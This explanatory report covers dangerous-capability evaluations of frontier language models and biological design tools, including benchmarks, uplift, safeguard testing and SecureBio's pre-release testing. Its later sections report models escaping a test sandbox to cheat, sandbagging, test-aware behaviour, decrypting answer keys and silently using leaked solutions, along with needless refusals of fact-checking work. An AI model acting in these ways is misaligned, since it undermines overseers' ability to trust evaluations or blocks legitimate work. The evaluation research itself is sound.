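# Dangerous-capability evaluation of frontier language models and biological design tools

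## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured assessment of whether an AI system could materially help someone cause severe harm. Typical subjects are weapons development and cyberattacks. Developers run many of these evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

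This report covers two kinds of AI system. Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design parts of living systems.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Explaining how vaccines work, however well, doesn't weaken any such constraint, but helping an untrained person fix a failed laboratory step might, if lack of skill was what was stopping them. An evaluator therefore has to find out both whether the model can give that help and whether lack of skill was the real obstacle.

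### Origins in 2023 and 2024

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that AI developers, who already tested models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language, also test for capabilities that could kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine, including hacking, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to escape its developer's computers and keep itself running. A month later, Sandbrink (2023) coined the term "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* and argued that such tools carry a different risk from chatbots. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described the evaluation methods of the time as largely qualitative and bespoke. That same year, a US executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological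 and nuclear weapons (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). In December, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Published work then grew quickly. A partial list of public biological evaluations compiled by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, has three entries for 2023 and fifteen for 2024.

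### Four things an evaluation can measure

Evaluators measure what a system can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold, and how much it helps a person. A reassuring result on one of these provides little evidence about the others.

Capability is what the system can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance, an effort evaluators call elicitation. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends adjusting the prompts, giving the model software tools and training it further. Evaluators usually measure capability before the developer adds protections, because a refusal would hide the ability being tested.

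Propensity is what the system tends to do, such as whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists being shut down. Shevlane and colleagues treat these as questions of alignment. A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous, since it may obey a malicious user. Capability and propensity can also combine. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing a hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

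Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals and classifiers that block requests. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a simple test of safeguards in which OpenAI's model received a mixture of benign and high-risk biological prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99% of the benign ones. The best performers on the same test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. The refusal rate doesn't measure how useful the answers would have been to someone who wanted to do harm.

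Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so their underlying capability is the same. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted users access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The two would therefore score differently on a test of safeguards but the same on a capability test that got past them.

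Uplift is how much better a person performs with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Evaluators measure it by testing people. A model may answer hard questions well and still provide little uplift if its users ask the wrong things, mistrust good advice or fail at the physical work.

### Language models and biological design tools

A language model takes a request in words and answers in words or code. Sandbrink worried that these models may make tasks accessible to more people by lowering the expertise required, since they can combine scattered sources, explain things at a beginner's level and point out matters the user did not know to ask about. A biological design tool takes biological data and returns a prediction or a new design. Its output means little to a layperson, but the tool may raise the ceiling of what a skilled user can achieve. Sandbrink argued that if both kinds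 of system improve, more people could reach a higher ceiling.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a design is still only a digital prediction. Somebody has to make it and test it, and AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence.

The two kinds of system also come from different research cultures. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* compares them on most of the points below. The count of tools comes from a survey that Chan and colleagues cite.

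| | Frontier language models | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | A handful of technology companies | Many research groups in many countries; one survey found 1,107 biological tools across 76 countries |
| Cost to develop | Very high at the frontier | Relatively low |
| Typical users | Anyone who can type a question | People with scientific and programming training |
| Usual release | Through the developer's own service, though capable open-weight models exist | Open for anyone to download and modify |
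| Main concern | Lower barriers for people with less expertise | A higher ceiling for people with more |

These differences affect which tests are useful. Safeguard testing takes up much of the effort on chatbots, but few design tools have safeguards to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any. Users can also remove the safeguards from most models they can download.

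Direct testing is also riskier for biological design tools than for chatbots. Chatbot testers mostly ask whether a non-expert could obtain information that experts already have. Halstead argues that evaluating a design tool might require testing whether it can produce dangerous information that nobody has yet, and that testers could confirm the answer only through hazardous experiments. This risk is a strong argument for indirect methods, though they leave evaluators with weaker evidence about design tools than about chatbots.

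Sandbrink's division describes a general tendency, and it has become less clear-cut since 2023. Language models can now operate specialised tools for users, and Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude autonomously designed new proteins that laboratory experiments validated. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* therefore treats frontier language models as a possible source of both lower barriers and a higher ceiling.

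### Threat models

A score on a virology test means little without a threat model, which is a statement of who might use the knowledge and for what. NIST calls this a "threat profile" and asks developers to write one before they train a model. It asks them to identify the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself.

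The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of evaluations divides the path to a biological attack into broad stages, from the first idea through design, acquisition and production to release. An evaluator can then ask where a given actor would get stuck without AI. Help with a stage the actor could already complete adds little to the risk, even if the help looks expert.

An evaluation's conclusion can reverse depending on which actor it considers. Chan and colleagues reason that a person working alone gains mainly information and troubleshooting advice, and still lacks enough practical skill. An organised group can pool its skills to act on the same information. Insiders can bypass verification and monitoring that would stop others. A state programme may gain less in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but its staff and facilities could make even a modest improvement matter more.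 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing dispute over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes existing experts more efficient, which no single study of either group can settle.

### Marginal risk

NIST's guidance focuses on marginal risk, the additional risk that a model introduces. Libraries and search engines already provide a great deal of information about biology, and Halstead notes that thousands of people can already create viruses from scratch without AI. An evaluator who ignored this would attribute existing dangers to the model.

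Uplift puts the comparison into numbers:

uplift = success rate with existing tools and the AI system − success rate with existing tools alone

Suppose that 20 of every 100 novices complete a task with a search engine, and 30 of every 100 complete it with a search engine and a language model. The uplift is ten percentage points. Evaluators can also report it as a ratio, 1.5, and the choice affects how alarming the result sounds. For example, a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 is a threefold gain, even though nearly everyone still fails.

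The result depends on the baseline. In its own trials, Anthropic compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet, because it considers the internet the most easily accessible alternative (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). NIST also counts existing AI models as alternatives. That is realistic, but if evaluators compare each new model only with the one before it, every release may look like a small increase in capability while the total increase since before AI keeps growing. To measure AI's total effect, evaluators also need a baseline without AI.

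Uplift is only one part of risk. To estimate risk, NIST recommends that developers also consider the number and motives of malicious actors, the remaining physical barriers and society's ability to defend itself, which model tests cannot measure.

### Thresholds and errors

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that developers tend to tie their decisions to capability because capability is easier to evaluate than risk. A capability threshold is a level of capability that a developer or regulator has said will trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish such thresholds.

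An evaluation can produce a false negative or a false positive. A false negative is a finding that a dangerous capability is absent when it is present, perhaps because the testers had less time or skill than a determined attacker would have. The developer may then release the model without adequate protection. A false positive is a finding that a capability is dangerous when it would not be in practice. The resulting unnecessary refusals and restrictions mostly burden legitimate researchers.

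NIST considers both errors in its advice on quick automated tests. A developer can use these tests as evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a model that fails easy questions after a serious attempt at elicitation is unlikely to manage harder work that depends on the answers. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model has the capability, because a model may do well on simple benchmarks but poorly under realistic conditions. NIST therefore treats a worrying or inconclusive result as a reason to run slower and more precise tests.

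*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests at the time could not, in general, rule out a given harmful capability. That year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. News that a model has reached a threshold can therefore mean that testers found a capability or, much more weakly, that they could not rule it out. By September 2026, Anthropic had made a firmer claim about at least one model, judging with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

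### Why biology gets so much attention

Developers test for other hazards too. Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos 5.1 cover hacking and the automation of AI research. OpenAI (2026) reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was the company's first to reach what it calls the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

According to Anthropic, every safety framework that the leading developers had released by September 2025 covers biology. Anthropic says it is concerned because a biological attack could spread far beyond its first target, and because materials and equipment that used to be hard to get have become cheaper and more standardised.

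Biology is also awkward to evaluate because it lies between cyberattacks and nuclear weapons in how much of the work a model could do. Testers can let a model attempt much of a cyberattack inside a closed network, whereas a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised facilities that no chatbot can provide. In biology, knowledge and troubleshooting matter a lot, but somebody still has to obtain materials and do the bench work. Evaluators must therefore judge how far success with knowledge and troubleshooting carries over to the physical work.

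### The main methods

Evaluators have five main methods:

- Question sets, or benchmarks, pose the same problems to every model and compare the scores, often with those of human specialists.
- Agent tasks give a model software tools and a goal, and measure whether it can carry out a piece of work from start to finish.
- In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and adapt as they go, in search of harmful abilities or weak safeguards.
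- Human trials assign people to work with or without the AI system and compare how well they do.
- Literature-based assessment, which Halstead recommends for biological design tools, reviews published evidence of what a tool can do and generates no new hazardous results.

Human trials come closest to measuring uplift, but researchers cannot run them on actual weapons work because such a study might break national law or an international treaty. They often substitute what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls benign proxy tasks, such as growing harmless bacteria, and then have to argue that the proxy resembles the dangerous task closely enough.

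Human trials are also slow. A large one can take months, and developers may release several new models in the meantime. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a shortcut: take the models that have already been through human trials, fit a statistical relation between their benchmark scores and the uplift that the trials found, and use it to forecast uplift for a new model from its scores alone. In its simplest form the forecast is a weighted sum,

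U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where U is the uplift, each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight that the earlier data assign to that benchmark. Researchers would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast passes a set level. The forecast is only as good as the assumption behind it, that a given rise in test scores will help people as much with the next model as it did with the last.

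## How do evaluators test what a language model can do in biology?

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra for testing on 26 October 2026, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November OpenAI sent updated versions, close to the ones it planned to launch. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's public summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), came out on 2 December.

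The assessment had four parts. SecureBio gave the model sets of hard questions and multi-step computer tasks to carry out as an agent, and measured how often it refused hazardous requests and answered harmless ones. SecureBio's virologists also questioned it by hand to test its knowledge of high-risk topics and how readily it discussed them. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose the methods. SecureBio had eighteen days, which is short for this much work but longer than the week it had with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

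### Several versions of one model

Commercial chatbots usually have trained refusals and blocking classifiers as two separate safeguards. An evaluator who tests only the finished product can't easily tell which safeguard stopped a request, or what the model would have answered without them.

OpenAI supplied several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, all built on the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model's weights). One had the biological classifiers switched off but kept the refusals the model had learned. Another, which OpenAI calls "railfree" and has not released, had neither the classifiers nor the learned refusals. The others had the full protections of the public product. SecureBio could therefore measure ability on the variants that refused least and use the others to see what a member of the public would encounter.

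### How virologists wrote and checked the questions

SecureBio's best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which it published with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions. A typical question describes an experiment, often with a picture of the result, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

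According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks AI scores, each question in the test had to cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find through a web search, and other experts had to review it. The test is meant to measure tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers pick up from practice and from each other and rarely write down. A model can answer a textbook question because its training data included the textbook. Review by other virologists helps catch questions where the author's answer is wrong or reflects only the custom of one laboratory.

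VCT is marked much more strictly than an ordinary multiple-choice test. Each question has several statements, and the test-taker earns the point only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A question with five statements has 32 possible combinations, so a random guess has about a 3% chance of success, compared with 25% on a question with four options and one right answer. SecureBio grades answers on some of its other tests against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain.

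Language models also give different answers on different attempts. SecureBio's published VCT scores therefore rest on at least ten runs per model.

To set the expert baseline, the test's developers gave virologists questions in their own specialties and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged about 22% (SecureBio now uses 21.6%).

### What a score of 61% means

GPT-6.2 Astra scored approximately 61% with its classifiers off, nearly three times the expert baseline. When the test came out, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%.

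All-or-nothing marking exaggerates differences in knowledge, so the model doesn't necessarily know three times as much virology as a virologist. Suppose every question had five statements, and a mistake on one didn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of the questions right, while someone who judged 91% correctly would get 0.91⁵, or about 62%. On these made-up but reasonable assumptions, the experts know a great deal but seldom judge all five statements in a question correctly.

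Another way to put the gap in proportion comes from Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, who ran 27 language models through eight biology tests, ten times each. In a forum post on the study, Justen rescales each result so that zero is expert level and one is a perfect score:

rescaled score = (model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy)

For GPT-6.2 Astra on VCT, this gives (0.61 − 0.216) / (1 − 0.216), or about 0.50. The model's score is about halfway between the average expert's score and a perfect score.

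GPT-6.2 Astra could not have answered 61% of such strict questions correctly if the answer key were mostly noise, so the virologists' score of 22% on a test written by virologists doesn't show that the answers are arbitrary. A model might still exploit shortcuts, such as question writers' tendency to make true statements longer than false ones. SecureBio designed an updated version of the test, VCT-v2, to resist shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored approximately 61% on that too. The two versions may differ in difficulty, so the matching scores aren't conclusive, but they are evidence against shortcuts explaining most of the model's score.

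So the gap between models and virologists on VCT is probably real, but it is a gap in solving written problems. For these problems, someone has already noticed that the experiment failed, photographed the right thing and written down the relevant facts. A beginner at a laboratory bench has to do all of that before a model can help, and then has to carry out the advice by hand. The baseline also comes from individual virologists, so VCT doesn't compare models with a working laboratory, where people can ask colleagues and repeat the experiment.

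### Small differences and mixed results

The comparison with experts is robust because the gap is large, about 39 percentage points. Comparisons between successive models are less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions of VCT, a difference of about ten questions on a 322-question test. The four GPT-6.2 Astra variants in SecureBio's chart share the same underlying checkpoint, but their scores range from about 59% to 62%, a spread about as wide as the improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

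SecureBio's other question sets don't show a clear improvement either. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes three that SecureBio keeps private, which makes it less likely that the answers appeared in a model's training data. GPT-6.2 Astra scored modestly higher than earlier models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but lower on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge. It still far exceeded the median expert across the knowledge tests. All of these scores are "refusal-corrected", meaning that they leave out questions the model declined to answer, so they don't measure how much help a user of the public product would get.

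SecureBio concluded that the model remained highly capable but was not a distinct step up in biology. Earlier in the year, by contrast, SecureBio had found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model it had previously tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks. One mixed result from the later evaluation is weak evidence of a plateau, but it shows why evaluators use several question sets, since VCT alone would have suggested steady progress and World-Class Biology alone a decline.

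### A fault hidden by the finished product

In ReproBAIT, one of SecureBio's agent tasks, the model has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers about them. GPT-6.2 Astra did well on it. On another task, which is itself hazardous, GPT-6.2 Astra's railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant.

On the hazardous task, the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant with its classifiers off refused almost no requests, which SecureBio considers its most consequential finding. Earlier OpenAI models, also tested with their classifiers off, had refused every request on this task. SecureBio reported the problem in its preliminary findings, and OpenAI supplied a corrected variant that refused every request.

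| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Model's own refusals | Biological classifiers | Requests refused on the hazardous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Removed | Off | 0% |
| First variant without classifiers | In place | Off | 2.1% |
| Corrected variant without classifiers | In place | Off | 100% |
| Variants with full public protections | In place | On | 100% |

The last row shows why OpenAI needed to supply more than one version of the model. With the classifiers on, the model refused every request in the assessment, so a tester with only the public product would have given it a perfect score and missed the fault.

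SecureBio argues that a fault in a model matters even behind a working classifier, because classifiers can fail or be absent. A determined user may find a way past them, and a developer may switch them off for customers it trusts. The model's own refusals are then the only protection left.

OpenAI learned from SecureBio where the model had failed and aimed its repair at that failure. A perfect score after that repair is therefore weaker evidence about how the model handles other hazardous requests than a perfect score at the first attempt would have been. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training).

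SecureBio's general refusal test, BioTIER, also checks for needless refusals. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, describes such a case in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). Turner had written a review of research on AI and biosecurity and used a group of Claude agents to check its facts against the cited papers. Nearly every model Turner tried eventually refused because of the subject matter, and Turner finished the checking by hand.

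### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI ran its own biological evaluations of GPT-6.2 while SecureBio was doing its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts them into tests for its "High" capability threshold, tests for its "Critical" threshold, and additional tests for information only. Roughly, a model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help with known threats, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

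OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, noted that scores had fallen slightly on the High tests and risen slightly overall on the Critical ones. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserve the Critical label but could not confidently rule it out, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. The slight drop on the High tests is consistent with SecureBio's mixed results, but it matters little to OpenAI's decision because a model can do slightly worse than its predecessor and still be well past the threshold.

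Several newer tests are meant to measure something closer to research than a question set can. Turner (2026) picks out three of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict the result of an experiment. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Using unpublished results avoids a weakness of published question sets, whose answers a model may have seen in training. But with only 21 results, one lucky prediction would move the score by nearly five percentage points if OpenAI simply counted correct predictions.

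EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent a new method for making a prediction in computational biology, such as how stable a protein will be. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts results that the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately. Separate grading is sensible because new methods don't always work and accurate ones aren't always new. OpenAI tests for this ability because open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody thought to test for.

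The third is a laboratory automation test by Sequitur Research, an outside group. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra had to design and run a project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It worked with three harmless organisms, operated the instruments, recovered from its own mistakes and interpreted the data, without human guidance once the run had begun. This test is much closer to real work than VCT is. However, the simulated laboratory was advanced and well resourced, which made the task easier for the model. Few of the people evaluators worry about have a laboratory like that.

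OpenAI also tried a new form of expert probing, in which two leading experts in pandemic science used the railfree variant as if they were adversaries without specialised knowledge. They tested whether short, open-ended prompts would draw out sensitive ideas that are not public, and judged that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or novel. This is mildly reassuring about unskilled users, but much less so about what a specialist could obtain with more elaborate prompts. OpenAI kept the details secret for safety reasons, so outsiders have to take the verdict largely on trust.

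Unlike VCT, where a score of 61% can be compared with 21.6%, the exploratory tests have no reference point. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have even an indicative threshold for what would be concerning in the laboratory simulation. At least for now, the more a test resembles real research, the harder its scores are to interpret.

### Questions that no longer separate the models

Question sets become less informative as models improve. In Justen's study, which covered models released up to April 2025, the best models beat the expert baselines on three of the eight tests without software tools. Several older tests showed signs of saturation, meaning that the top models score so high that their scores barely distinguish them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight developers and found the same pattern across the published benchmarks they relied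 on, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. Epoch AI considers VCT more informative than the older sets because it targets the relevant tacit knowledge more directly.

A team at the research organisation RAND has looked at the problem question by question. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, wanted to know what benchmark data can reveal about what AI can do now that it couldn't do before. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Instead of treating every question as worth the same, the method estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

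P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

If two models have abilities of 4 and 5 and a is 1, they succeed 98% and 99% of the time on an easy question with a difficulty of 0, so their results on it barely help evaluators tell which is better. On a question with a difficulty of 4.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time. On a benchmark made up mostly of easy questions, the two models will have nearly equal average scores despite the real difference in their abilities.

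Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in the biology benchmarks no longer separate the models. A set of harder tasks still does, and recent gains are concentrated in these tasks, which theory links to real-world risk. A model's overall score can therefore stay flat while the model improves on the questions that matter most. However, better statistics on the same questions can't confirm the theory that links them to risk.

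SecureBio's assessment and the RAND study complement each other. SecureBio examined one model in depth, with its safeguards on and off, and could get a fault repaired before release. RAND's approach is suited to finding out which questions are still worth asking.

### From a score to an estimate of risk

Turner's review examines the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. It draws on hundreds of papers and considers benchmarks alongside trials with human users, studies of safeguards and developers' safety policies. Turner warmly praises the people who build the tests. But risk depends on people and circumstances that no model test can measure, as NIST's guidance also implies.

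An analyst could not estimate the probability of harm from GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% alone. The model earned that score with its classifiers switched off, answering questions that virologists had written, and no novice took part. The analyst would also need to know how well ordinary users draw out and apply the same knowledge, how often the public safeguards fail, and how many people would try to cause harm. A question set provides none of those numbers. Justen similarly complains that most benchmarks still measure what models know and not what they can do. Epoch AI notes that even when models max out a test of laboratory skills, it is hard to be certain what that implies about risk.

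Benchmarks can understate the risk as well as overstate it. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. They want tests based on the structure of the whole task, so that evaluators can see whether a model helps with each element of success. They disagree with more sceptical readers mostly about how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge that a model can put into words, which more benchmark questions of the same kind won't settle.

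Benchmarks can serve as an early warning even if they don't estimate risk. SecureBio had preliminary results in four days, far sooner than a large human trial could deliver any. The same questions work on every model, so evaluators can compare developers and follow a trend over years. Evaluators can also run the questions on open-weight models without anyone's permission. A sharp rise in scores can prompt the slower tests that NIST recommends, and perhaps stronger safeguards while the developer waits for the results.

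An early-warning test needs a score at which people have agreed to act, and room for scores to rise. By that standard, VCT's main warning came in April 2025, when o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. Another three points in November 2026 adds very little. The harder tasks that Ellison and colleagues identified and simulations like Sequitur's are better suited to provide the next warning, once someone has decided what score on them would be a cause for concern.

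## Why can a test miss or overstate a capability?

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test depends on SecureBio's choices, such as leaving out refused questions, as well as on the model's knowledge. Other choices would have given the same model a different score, and a bad choice can produce a false negative or a false positive.

### Weak elicitation

Testers need skill to get the best out of a model. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had some of its in-house science fellows probe the model for dangerous biological help. The fellows found that they needed their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out anything useful. A less knowledgeable tester would presumably have got less, and might have underestimated the model. Outside chemistry experts disagreed about how much the model helped. Two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's,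 while a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4.

The software around the model can also affect test results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a later biology exercise in which teams reported "significant operational issues". Anthropic traced these to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. Someone with better tools wouldn't have had the same trouble.

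Even routine test settings can change how models rank. Anthropic recently updated how it runs the Virology Capabilities Test to support the reasoning settings of newer models. With the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55%, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which is another reason to ignore gaps of three or four points between models.

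### Refusals counted as failures

Refusals affect a model's score. In an invented example, a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, answers 36 correctly and gets the other 24 wrong.

score on all questions = 36 / 100 = 36%

score on the questions it answered = 36 / (100 − 40) = 60%

The first figure measures how many correct answers a user would get from this version of the model by asking each question once. The second is refusal-corrected, like SecureBio's scores, and measures how often the model is right when it attempts an answer.

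The model could have answered anywhere from 36 of the 100 questions correctly, if it would have got all 40 refused questions wrong, to 76, if it would have got them all right. The 60% is a good estimate only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. They may well be harder, since the most hazardous questions are often specialised, and in that case the 60% is too high.

A better solution is to test a variant with reduced safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". Anthropic found that refusals tended to lower results in its expert probing, its human trials and its automated tests on known biological weapons, so it took several of the Mythos 5.1 scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. But even the helpful-only model occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doubts that this changed its conclusions. Anthropic also suspects that some of the poor scientific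 judgement its testers saw may be worse in the helpful-only variant than in the ordinary model.

### Too few runs

A model that succeeds only some of the time can easily fail a test that allows only a few attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and tests whether a model can break into them from start to finish. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

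If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is

P(no success) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a test with one attempt would miss the capability 70% of the time, a test with three attempts 34% of the time, and a test with ten attempts about 3% of the time. Even ten failures don't prove inability, because a model with a 25% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

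Developers also differ in how they score repeated attempts. Many of the cyber tests that Epoch AI reviewed report the average success rate of a single attempt, but OpenAI reports some of its results as the chance of at least one success in 12 or 16 attempts. A model with a 30% success rate would score 30% by the first method and almost 99% by the second, with 12 attempts. The second method is more relevant to a hacker who can retry easily and see at once when something works than to a novice in a laboratory, who may not be able to tell which of 12 answers is right.

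### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for it in 800 randomly chosen transcripts of Mythos 5.1, 500 from biology tests and 300 from cyber tests. A second model graded each transcript for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10.

That is decent evidence against frequent, visible sandbagging. But Anthropic calls the audit lightweight, and it would miss a model that underperformed without showing it in its written reasoning. The same system card describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in that reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

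*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026), however, cites recent results in which language models performed worse on tests that seemed to be about safety than on those that seemed to be about capability. If that also happens in biology tests, reassuring scores would be least reliable on safety tests, where evaluators most need them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can underperform selectively only if it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness, and it is becoming more common. Anthropic measures it with tools that translate a model's internal activity into plain language, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results for four models. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the internal readings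 suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These transcripts come from an audit of the models' behaviour, not from biology tests. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The direction isn't obvious. In some Mythos 5.1 transcripts, Anthropic's tools suggested that the model believed it was in a fake environment testing whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. A safeguard test would count that as a failure, though the model might have refused a request it took to be real.

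The most direct measurement so far of how models behave when told they are being tested comes from a small study. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that contained a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but evaluators could use the same design for capability tests by asking the same questions with and without a sentence about their purpose and comparing the scores.

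Developers can't easily train evaluation awareness out of a model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small training run in which evaluation awareness rose even though researchers had removed every example that showed it.

### Remembered answers and shortcuts

False positives often occur because the model already has the answers. It may have memorised them in training, so some developers search their training data for leaked test questions. It may also find them during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an example from BrowseComp, a test of how well models can find obscure information on the web. Answers to the test had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, Opus 4.6 also worked out which test it was taking and decrypted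 the answer key.

A model may use a leaked answer without disclosing it. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 programming tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files, the model did this 70.1% of the time. An evaluator who checked only whether the program worked would have credited the model with solving the problem.

A rule meant to block shortcuts can make a test understate a capability. In CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, a model gets a description of a known flaw in a program and must use that flaw to crash the program. To exclude crashes with other causes, the benchmark counts a crash only if it no longer happens once the flaw is repaired. But Epoch AI found that the instructions don't make this rule very clear. Frontier models cause a crash more than 95% of the time when any crash counts, so some of their failures under the stricter rule may come from misunderstanding the task.

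### Unreliable graders

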